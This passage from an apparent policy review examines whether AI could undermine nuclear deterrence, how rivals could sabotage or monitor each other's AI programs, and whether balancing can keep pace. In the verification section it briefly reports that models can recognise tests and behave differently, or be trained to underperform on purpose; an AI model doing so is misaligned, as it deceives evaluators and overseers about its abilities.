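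Submarines are already very hard to find, because seawater blocks radar and distorts sound. Lalwani's colleague Sam Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. He added that one submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous.

A country that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver warheads in other ways. Fearon mentions smuggling small bombs into an enemy's cities and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia seems to be developing partly because it worries about American missile defenses. His co-author Andrew Lim suggests that if AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarines could not follow.

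Command networks are probably easier to attack than the weapons. Governments can disconnect much of the equipment from outside networks, but submarines and some mobile launchers have to receive their orders by radio or sound. But Fearon points out that disabling the network would only delay retaliation. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone restored contact.

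### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends more than the attacker. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defense would become cheaper than attack. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

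Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a smaller change. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. Eliminating both would cut costs by roughly 50 to 70 percent. A tenfold cut would also require production to become about 70 to 80 percent cheaper, and the interceptor example needs a hundredfold cut. Pimpale points out that small production runs and testing make some parts expensive. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

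He also assumes in his example that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival whose AI was six months behind would soon make similar savings on its own missiles and decoys, so the argument applies mainly when the rival has no advanced AI or is very far behind.

In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale considers a surprise strike in peacetime the most feasible attack. Most missile submarines are then in port, bombers are at their airfields, and Russian and Chinese missile trucks are in their garrisons. The attacker would have to find only a handful of submarines at sea. It could hit everything else with missiles that arrive in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

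This is a better objection to Fearon than the one about cost, because a country with weapons on land, at sea and in the air may rely on a few submarines on an ordinary day. A worried government could fix the problem fairly quickly by sending more submarines to sea and more trucks onto the roads. But it would then have to keep its forces on higher alert, which would make an accident more likely.

The attacker would also need to stop any missiles that survived. Pimpale says the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, and he envisages about 100,000 more in orbit. Another essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, gives a reason to doubt that even these would be enough. Interceptors in orbit are spread around the planet, and so few are near any one launch site at a given moment that reliably destroying one North Korean missile as it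 climbed would take more than 1,600 of them. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area. China's new silos could launch about five times as many, so the first strike would have to destroy most of those missiles on the ground.

### When science moves faster than shipbuilding

Fearon's answer to many of these threats is that the defender will respond, but that takes time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, so the decade to 2040 brings a century of progress at the old pace. The United States began building the first of its Columbia-class missile submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). It plans to keep the class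 in service until late in the century. In OpenAI's scenario, before the last of the twelve submarines had deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of the class's service.

Submarines might be detected magnetically, because their metal hulls slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors can pick up very faint distortions but must be kept extremely cold. AI might help scientists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make such sensors easier to use in large numbers. Pruet and colleagues reported no confirmed breakthrough and presented the scenario as an illustration rather than a forecast.

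The magnetic distortion from a submarine's hull weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive can detect the same hull from only 10 times as far away. Covering all the world's oceans would take about 115 million sensors with a range of 1 kilometer, or a little over a million with a range of 10 kilometers. Even the smaller number would be an enormous project, though a country with automated factories might manage it. A country that knew its rival's patrol areas would need far fewer sensors.

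Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI creates military advantages faster than rivals can adapt to them. If it does, a country's weapons could be vulnerable for a time. Rivals would probably notice a million sensors going into the sea, but they might not notice a program that finds submarines in data the attacker already collects. This is the weakest point in Fearon's case, because a government will not adopt new countermeasures against a threat it doesn't know about. The attacker would still have to trust a program it had never tested in war, so a deliberate attack on the United States, Russia or China remains unlikely.

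### What frightened governments might do

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) are unsure whether AI could disarm a nuclear power. Nuclear weapons use fairly simple technology, and hackers cannot reach them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. But a government that feared losing its deterrent might take dangerous steps to protect it. It could let more officers order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. It could also build a "dead hand," which would fire automatically unless someone kept sending it a coded signal.

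Some countries have already moved in this direction. The Modern War Institute essay notes that Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority downward if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack threatening its nuclear command system would trigger an automatic nuclear strike. AI could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war by frightening governments, even if it never makes a disarming strike possible.

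*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that trying to disarm a major nuclear power would be too risky, but argues that arsenals protect their owners only for a time. A country with advanced AI, such as China, could use that time to improve its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its economy would become obsolete and its government might eventually collapse, as the Soviet Union's did. Smaller nuclear powers would be weaker still. The leading country could also make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war.

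North Korea is a strong counterexample to the economic part of this argument, because it has been far poorer than its enemies for decades and its nuclear weapons still make it very dangerous to invade. The argument about small demands is harder to answer. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, and they doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A nuclear power that fell far behind in AI might keep its own territory but lose much of its influence abroad.

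Deterrence by punishment also requires the attacker to value what it could lose. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* objected that an AI with backup copies might accept the destruction of 99 percent of its side, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild. The author replied that human rulers might also become less careful with their citizens' lives if machines did most of the work.

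### Four candidates for an AI second strike

Even a secure nuclear arsenal may not protect an AI project, because a rival could sabotage the project in ways that would not justify nuclear war. AI powers might therefore want an AI second-strike force. To match the nuclear forces of 1972, that force would have to survive an attack with enough left to reach the attacker. It would also have to deter a rival without parity and stay effective for years.

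| Candidate | Survives an attack? | Can punish the attacker? | Works without parity? | Stays effective for years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed data centers and copied models | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Ability to rebuild | Mostly, if chip supplies continue | No | No | No |
| Cyber retaliation | Uncertain | Yes, if its access survives | Doubtful | No |
| Existing nuclear weapons | Yes, on present evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes, with maintenance |

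Copies of a model are easy to hide, but they need a lot of computing power to be useful. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, which models attacks on data centers and chip factories, estimates that even extensive attacks would delay a country's AI by roughly one to five years. The attacker would have to hit dozens of sites to delay it by several years.

Commercial backup systems, however, are a poor guide to surviving a war. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers damaged several sites at once, so the standard arrangements for switching between sites failed (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Tom's Hardware reported that repairs would take months (*Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*).

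A government could recover much faster by pooling the computers it had left. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, its leading AI company uses 20, and an attack destroys 70. If the government gives the company 90 percent of the remaining 30, the company has 27 units, more than before the attack. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* finds that pooling on this scale could nearly cancel the delay from a large attack, though other users would lose their computers.

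Dispersal and rebuilding make an attack less worthwhile, so they can deter by denial. But a country may survive an attack without being able to punish it. If it gets its AI project running again after a year, its rival has gained a year and may have lost almost nothing.

Cyber retaliation can do real harm. A country could secretly gain access to a rival's power grid or banks in advance, then use it after losing its own data centers. But a software update can close off that access, and a rival with better AI might discover all of it at once. Jim Mitre of RAND warned in written testimony, reported by The Washington Times (2025), that advanced AI might allow a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disabled the victim's ability to retaliate in kind. A country could then lose its AI projects and its cyber deterrent together.

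Nuclear weapons have all four properties if Fearon is right that they will survive, but few people would believe a threat to use them over a corrupted training run. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that nuclear and conventional forces probably deter large physical attacks on American or Chinese AI. But a rival could expect no nuclear response to an attack below some unknown threshold. Threatening to damage the rival's AI in return may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome damage to both sides, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen.

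### How quickly a surviving AI force falls behind

Suppose effective AI capability, measured on a single scale, grows sixfold a year, about the rate implied by the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks. Two rivals each start at 100, and then sabotage halts one's progress.

| Length of the setback | Victim's capability | Rival's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 100 | 245 | About 2.4-fold |
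| One year | 100 | 600 | 6-fold |
| Two years | 100 | 3,600 | 36-fold |

Once the victim resumes its old rate of growth, the gap stops widening but does not close. It could keep widening if better AI also speeds up the leader's research. Nobody knows how much a sixfold gap would matter in a war or a negotiation; it might make little difference, or it might let the leader find every weakness in the victim's networks.

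Nuclear warheads stay useful much longer than AI hacking tools. American warheads designed in the 1970s and 1980s still deter, because the damage they would do to a city does not depend on how advanced the enemy's warheads are. An AI hacking tool may become useless within months if a rival's AI fixes the weaknesses it exploits. A country that relied on AI for deterrence would therefore have to stay nearly level with its rivals, and a long interruption to its AI development would give it a reason to retaliate before its remaining tools became obsolete.

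### Plans for surviving and deterring an attack

Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy for the United States, called Rideout, that draws on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI makes possible. The strategy aims to avoid a disaster whoever leads in AI, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

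Mazarr builds his proposed promise not to attack AI programs into a wider plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It has four parts:

- The United States and China back up that promise with openness and restraint.
- Intelligence agencies follow rivals' progress closely and become better at tracing attacks.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
- Society prepares for AI-related attacks and accidents by dispersing and defending data centers, protecting essential services and practicing recovery.

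Mazarr wants resilience to play a role like the one guaranteed retaliation played in the Cold War. It does so only partly, because it keeps an attack from succeeding but does not punish the attacker. He therefore also wants the United States to keep many different means of retaliating. His third recommendation, that the United States not fall behind, shows how far AI still is from nuclear deterrence, because a country with secure nuclear weapons can fall behind and still deter an attack. If China also insists on not falling behind, each country's investment will give the other a reason to speed up.

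In his chapter, Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AI projects into three approaches:

| Approach | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Hide, harden and duplicate facilities; disable a rival's means of attack first | Protection costs money in advance, and a rival can look for whatever remains exposed |
| Threaten and respond | Promise retaliation against more than the rival's AI | The rival has to believe the threat, and the victim has to identify the attacker |
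| Reassure and reward | Share technology; let rivals see more; leave some facilities vulnerable | Governments can break promises, and reputations change slowly |

Protection alone works poorly against attacks that require few resources. Suppose an act of sabotage uses 1 unit of resources and has a 5 percent chance of gaining the attacker 100. The attacker gains 4 on average, so it will try even though it will probably fail. If the victim also has a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker and imposing a loss of 30, the attacker loses 2 on average. Mueller considers a better ability to identify attackers clearly desirable. Unlike many military preparations, it gives a peaceful rival little to fear.

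Other measures conflict with one another. A country cannot fully protect its data centers and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, as MAIM recommends. Preparing to disable a rival's weapons first could convince the rival that an attack is coming.

Mueller also warns that leaders will act on what they believe AI can do, even if Fearon is right about its limits. He therefore advises the country that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential. But he doubts that the American government could do much to moderate expectations, because AI companies have a strong incentive to raise them in order to attract investment.

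## 2025 and 2026: whether rivals can see each other's AI

If leaders act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, as Mueller warned, it matters a great deal how much they can find out. Some parts of an AI program are as easy to see as a missile silo, but others leave almost no trace outside the building where the work is done.

### What shows from outside

AI needs a lot of equipment, which is hard to hide. Satellites can photograph a large data center and its power lines during construction. Advanced chips can be traced through records because a small number of factories make nearly all of them. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Rivals can also try any model a company has released.

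| Part of an AI program | Can a rival see it? | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Yes, from satellite images and power lines | What the computers are doing |
| Chips | Mostly, from factory and sales records | Smuggled chips and secret stockpiles |
| Released models | Yes, by using them | How the developer made them |
| Unreleased models | Only through spies or the developer's own disclosures | Usually everything |
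| Algorithms | Seldom | How much the developer gets out of each chip |

A developer with better algorithms gets a stronger model from the same chips. Barnett cites estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls, and they range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If an analyst knows exactly how many chips a rival has but not where in this range its progress lies, then after a year the analyst's highest estimate of what those chips can do will be 20 times the lowest. The missile gap was, at worst, an error of about the same size.

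Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, assumed that breakthroughs would stay fairly public because companies profit from publicity. That has held only in part. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic published results for three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Anyone judging Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it, and outsiders learned of the gap only because the company disclosed it.

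### Arnold's objection to deterrence by sabotage

MAIM requires governments to detect a rival's bid for dominance early enough to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Arnold, describes two ways this could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for such a bid, and attack. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first.

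Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centers are an unreliable guide to progress, since new algorithms or better use of data may matter as much.
- A breakthrough may come faster than intelligence agencies can detect it and governments can respond.
- The work goes on at many laboratories, some of them with several sites.
- Spying to follow a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so it can inflame the rivalry.

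Companies already face a version of the spying problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns in which rivals use networks of fraudulent accounts to copy what the company's models can do. Someone who only wanted to measure a model's abilities would also have to ask it many questions.

Poor information can lead a government to sabotage a rival on weak evidence. Suppose the government expects to lose 100 units if it fails to stop a real bid for dominance, and 20 from retaliation if it commits sabotage. If sabotage always works, it looks better than waiting whenever the chance that the bid is real exceeds 20 percent. A government that acts when the chance is just above 20 percent will be wrong almost four times out of five. Its rival then has little reason to hold back, because it could be sabotaged anyway if the government can't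 see its restraint.

The proposal acknowledges that states would have to tell dangerous projects from data centers that merely serve customers, and suggests AI-assisted inspections could help. Arnold replies that such inspections don't exist yet and may arrive too late. The United States and China may also differ in how well they can see each other's AI work. American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese ones publish many of their models but are probably much harder to infiltrate.

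### Two surprises

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less than leading American ones and needed much less equipment. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Yet DeepSeek wasn't hiding, and anyone could download the model, so a secret project would probably be harder to anticipate.

The other surprise came from Anthropic, an American company that outsiders had studied closely. In December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the computing it uses to train its models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that many recent gains had come from better algorithms. Laboratories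 usually keep such figures secret from competitors.

This matters for regulation because lawmakers have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. Anthropic called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. A rule that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of the year's Claude models.

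On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news really bad for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power, because unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had spoken of "most" models, so the strongest may have used more computing power. That is a fair point, but it would give monitors only a little more time, since better algorithms will also reduce the computing power that the strongest models need.

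### Why access may not settle the matter

In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, which had several plausible readings.

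METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put the share below 50 percent after accounting for growth in computing power for experiments. A foreign intelligence agency would normally have much less evidence than METR had.

Laboratories could instead publish an agreed measure of progress. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model has learned from text in the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but objected that this measure ignores the second stage, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems.

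Kaplan's figures appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored lower on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, though it was the weaker model. He also thinks a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model.

Testing the finished model avoids these problems, but models can sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it, and a developer could train one to do badly on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls protecting tests against such training "a very difficult open problem." A high score is better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one, because a model can hide an ability more easily than fake one.

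### The arms-control dead zone

Inspectors with full access could answer more of these questions, but governments are unlikely to let them in. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and AI is so widely used across a country's economy and armed forces that a close inspection would also reveal a lot of other information.

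One of these features alone might be manageable. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but states let inspectors into nuclear power plants because they learn little there about the country's conventional forces. To check an AI model, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between catching cheats and exposing secrets is therefore especially severe for AI.

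AI may push other technologies into the dead zone. Drones that monitor crops could scout a battlefield after small changes, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could shorten such conversions from months to hours. An autonomous cargo ship could carry missiles and look the same from the outside.

Vaynman and Volpe think policy can make military technology easier to recognize. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in remote underground silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. Governments could similarly run military AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, and Vaynman and Volpe want a cartel of leading states and companies to enforce such standards. This might work for weapons that use AI, but it would do much less about a race for AGI, since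 rivals would fear the civilian model itself.

### What could rivals check?

Several proposals try to learn something useful without a full inspection.

| Proposal | What it would prove | How a cheat could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Who has enough for a large training run, and where | Smuggle or stockpile chips, or split the training among small sites |
| Account for computing use | How much computing goes into making AI more capable | Use computers outside the audit, or mislabel the work |
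| Build guarantees into hardware | Chosen facts about a chip's location and work | Tamper with the devices, or use chips without them |

Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes a system in which governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centers and ban training runs above a set size. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones, and states may refuse to open military sites to inspectors. If rivals didn't trust the monitoring, a state could switch off its chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but it would lose the benefits of its existing AI.

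Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every computing job, separate the work that makes AI more capable from the rest, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its computing used for capability research from 66 to 20 percent. They admit the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 chips, and by Barnett's figures, training a leading model may take between 10,000 and 100,000.

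Another difficulty is deciding what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect definition and would rather include some harmless work than miss real capability research. Anthropic already publishes figures on how it divides its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems, but a rival government would still need a reason to trust those evaluators.

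Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would rely less on trust. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could certify that training a model used less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. If someone tampered with the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements. In principle, FlexHEG offers the best way out of the dead zone, because a rival would learn only the answer to an agreed question.

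The devices would have to resist attack by governments, and their makers would need constant supervision. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing one in every 1,000 devices, chosen at random. If a cheat slipped 1,000 bad devices into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But a thief might need only one bad device to extract a powerful model, and the test would catch that one 0.1 percent of the time. Aarne and Petrie would therefore add safeguards, such as inspectors from each bloc at the factories. Rival blocs could also each put a processor in each device's case, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results.

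Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to be less secure, and chips already in use would lack the devices. People would also still have to decide what FlexHEG should check. If nobody has a reliable test for a dangerous ability, the hardware can only certify the result of an unreliable test.

### Whether more openness would make rivals safer

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do or what would provoke them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster progress that rivals could follow through published tests, signs of computing use and companies' disclosures. Once AGI existed, it might help governments predict how others would react to their actions.

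Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fast competition is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety. Governments could reduce ambiguity by sharing information however fast AI develops, and slower development would give them more time to interpret it.

Openness also has risks. Mueller points out that it may make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack. A rival can use a list of data centers to choose targets, and an account of how a company trained its model helps others build their own. Kreps accepts that a state could lose out if it opened up and its rival did not.

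Accurate information can also frighten, as the growth of Russia's army frightened German leaders in 1914. The satellite photographs of 1961 calmed Americans because they showed fewer Soviet missiles than Americans had feared.

Missile submarines let the superpowers show how many weapons they had while hiding where the weapons were. AI rivals might similarly show what their models can do while keeping their methods secret. But data centers are much harder to hide than submarines, so this arrangement would be less secure.

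### The closing window for monitoring

Barnett warns that governments may lose the ability to monitor and restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Chips are spreading to more countries, researchers are learning to train models across separate sites, and better algorithms keep reducing the computing required. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can find any hidden cluster of 10,000 or more. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a cheat could train the model undetected after about two years, or after about seven months if it falls 60-fold a year.

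Once a dangerous model exists, controlling it is harder still. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a pocket-sized drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Barnett can't say where the point of no return is, and he thinks governments may recognize it only after they have passed it. He therefore wants them to act early by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and requiring new chips to report their location. These steps would cost much less than stopping AI development, and governments could take them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

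His argument applies mainly to agreements that must stop everyone from building a dangerous model. Rivals who only want to know who is ahead may be able to monitor each other for longer, because more chips still help a developer with good algorithms, and the largest data centers will remain easy to see.

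## 2025 and 2026: whether balancing can keep pace with AI

A government that sees a rival pulling ahead in AI needs time to catch up, find allies or protect itself. Past balancing relied on power shifting slowly enough to leave that time. If AI shifts power much faster, a government that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight while it can still win.

### How large a shift leads to war

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that war comes when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. He made four assumptions:

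- Neither side can commit to a future division of the benefits.
- Either side can use force to secure an expected share of them.
- Using force destroys some of them.
- The balance of power is changing.

A simplified version has two periods, each with benefits worth 1. It ignores the cost of war and assumes that both sides know the odds, that no other state joins in, and that whoever wins a war in the first period gets all the benefits of both periods. The declining state has a chance p₁ of winning now and p₂ of winning later, so fighting now is worth 2p₁. If it waits, the rising state can give it all of the first period's benefits but will concede no more than p₂ in the second. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + p₂, and the declining state attacks if 2p₁ − p₂ > 1.

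If its chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.9 and there is peace. If its chance falls to 0.2, the left-hand side is 1.2 and it attacks.

A longer version shows why speed matters. Suppose the benefits arrive every year, each year's benefits count for 90 percent as much as the previous year's, and war destroys 10 percent of their value.

| Chance of winning this year and next | Value of fighting now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
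|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, then 0.6 | 6.3 | 6.8 | Peace |
| 0.7, then 0.5 | 6.3 | 6.0 | War |
| 0.7, then 0.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | War |

In the longer version, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause war, because the rising state can hand over only one year's benefits before it grows stronger, and many more years follow. The declining state will accept a fall of up to about 16 points in the first year. But it could fall from 0.7 to 0.2 without a war if it lost 10 points a year for five years.

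Balancing can prevent the war if it works quickly. If allies could raise the declining state's chance of winning next year from 0.2 to 0.6, it would have no reason to attack now. If they needed three years to arm, it might attack before they were ready.

States are also less likely to attack when war would be very destructive. With the same numbers, if war destroyed more than about 38 percent of the benefits, the declining state would keep the peace even if it expected no chance of winning next year. Secure nuclear weapons can make war that destructive, but sabotage may look much less destructive.

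Powell's argument about territory suggests that rivals could bargain over AI dominance even if, as some people think, they cannot share it. If one side has a 70 percent chance of winning a war over something indivisible, both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds and skip the war, though it would be difficult to get the loser to accept the result.

The rising state could also limit its own future power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) notes that states have done this by setting up demilitarized zones and abandoning weapons programs, and asks why they don't always do so. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a limit on computing power that a rival could verify.

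### How long rivals used to take

Economic growth has seldom shifted power fast enough to cause this problem. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare." Military advances can come faster, but rivals have usually had years to respond.

| Advance or threat | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz, December 1805 | Russia, Prussia and Austria fought him together from August 1813 | Almost 8 years |
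| Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, December 1906 | Germany's first dreadnought entered service, October 1909 | Almost 3 years |
| The United States tested an atomic bomb, July 1945 | The Soviet Union tested one, August 1949 | 4 years |
| The United States tested a full hydrogen device, November 1952 | The Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb, November 1955 | 3 years |

In August 1953, only nine months after the United States tested its first hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union tested a less powerful design that also used fusion.

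These delays were dangerous only if the leader could do something decisive in the meantime. Napoleon could, and he had beaten each of his enemies by the time they united against him. Britain's dreadnoughts could not capture Berlin, and in 1949 American planners doubted that their atomic bombs could defeat the Soviet Union.

States can form alliances faster than they can build armies or weapons. After Napoleon lost his army in Russia in late 1812, Prussia joined his enemies within about three months and Austria within about eight. But both already had troops, and they had been fighting France on and off for twenty years.

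### How far behind the followers are

AI developers copy one another's advances much faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate comparison, it finds that the best open-weight models have been about 4 months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

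Followers may look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have already seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap in April, citing Stanford's AI Index. In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, even though Caixin's figure was lower, so the two probably used different measures. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying American models might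 leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

Percentages and months can describe the same gap. If the leading score rises by half a percent a month, a follower 3 percent behind is six months behind. Months are more useful here because they show roughly how long a leader has before others can do the same things. The real lead may be longer, since these comparisons cover only released models.

Matching a model is also easier than matching the equipment that runs it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centers. A country might copy a rival's best model within a year and still lack the computers to use it on the same scale.

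### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A seven-month lag would matter much more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

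Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. AI could be contributing a great deal without having changed the overall trend if other sources of progress have slowed. The October report is still better evidence about speed because it gives measurements.

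The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such estimates are hard to make, as METR and Tadepalli's disagreement over Anthropic shows.

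DeepMind's steady trend up to October does not rule out a sharp change in 2027. If the forecast is even roughly right, the change will come before a government could finish a submarine or chip factory it started building now.

### Gradual and abrupt gains

How rivals respond also depends on what each advance lets the leader do. In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues contrast AI that improves gradually as developers add resources with AI that improves in jumps. They imagine two countries, one permanently behind the other. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the follower can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI.

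A state that is behind in AI loses more by attacking than by waiting if gains are gradual, but it has a stronger reason to attack first if a small lead can quickly become decisive. Even before anyone knows the real pace, a government that believes it has time to respond is less likely to escalate.

Steady technical progress can still produce sudden military effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks good for ten steps and fails at the eleventh. A military whose AI can look only ten steps ahead will fall into the trap, while one whose AI can look eleven ahead will avoid it and may set such traps for others. A small improvement could therefore make a large difference in a few situations and almost none elsewhere.

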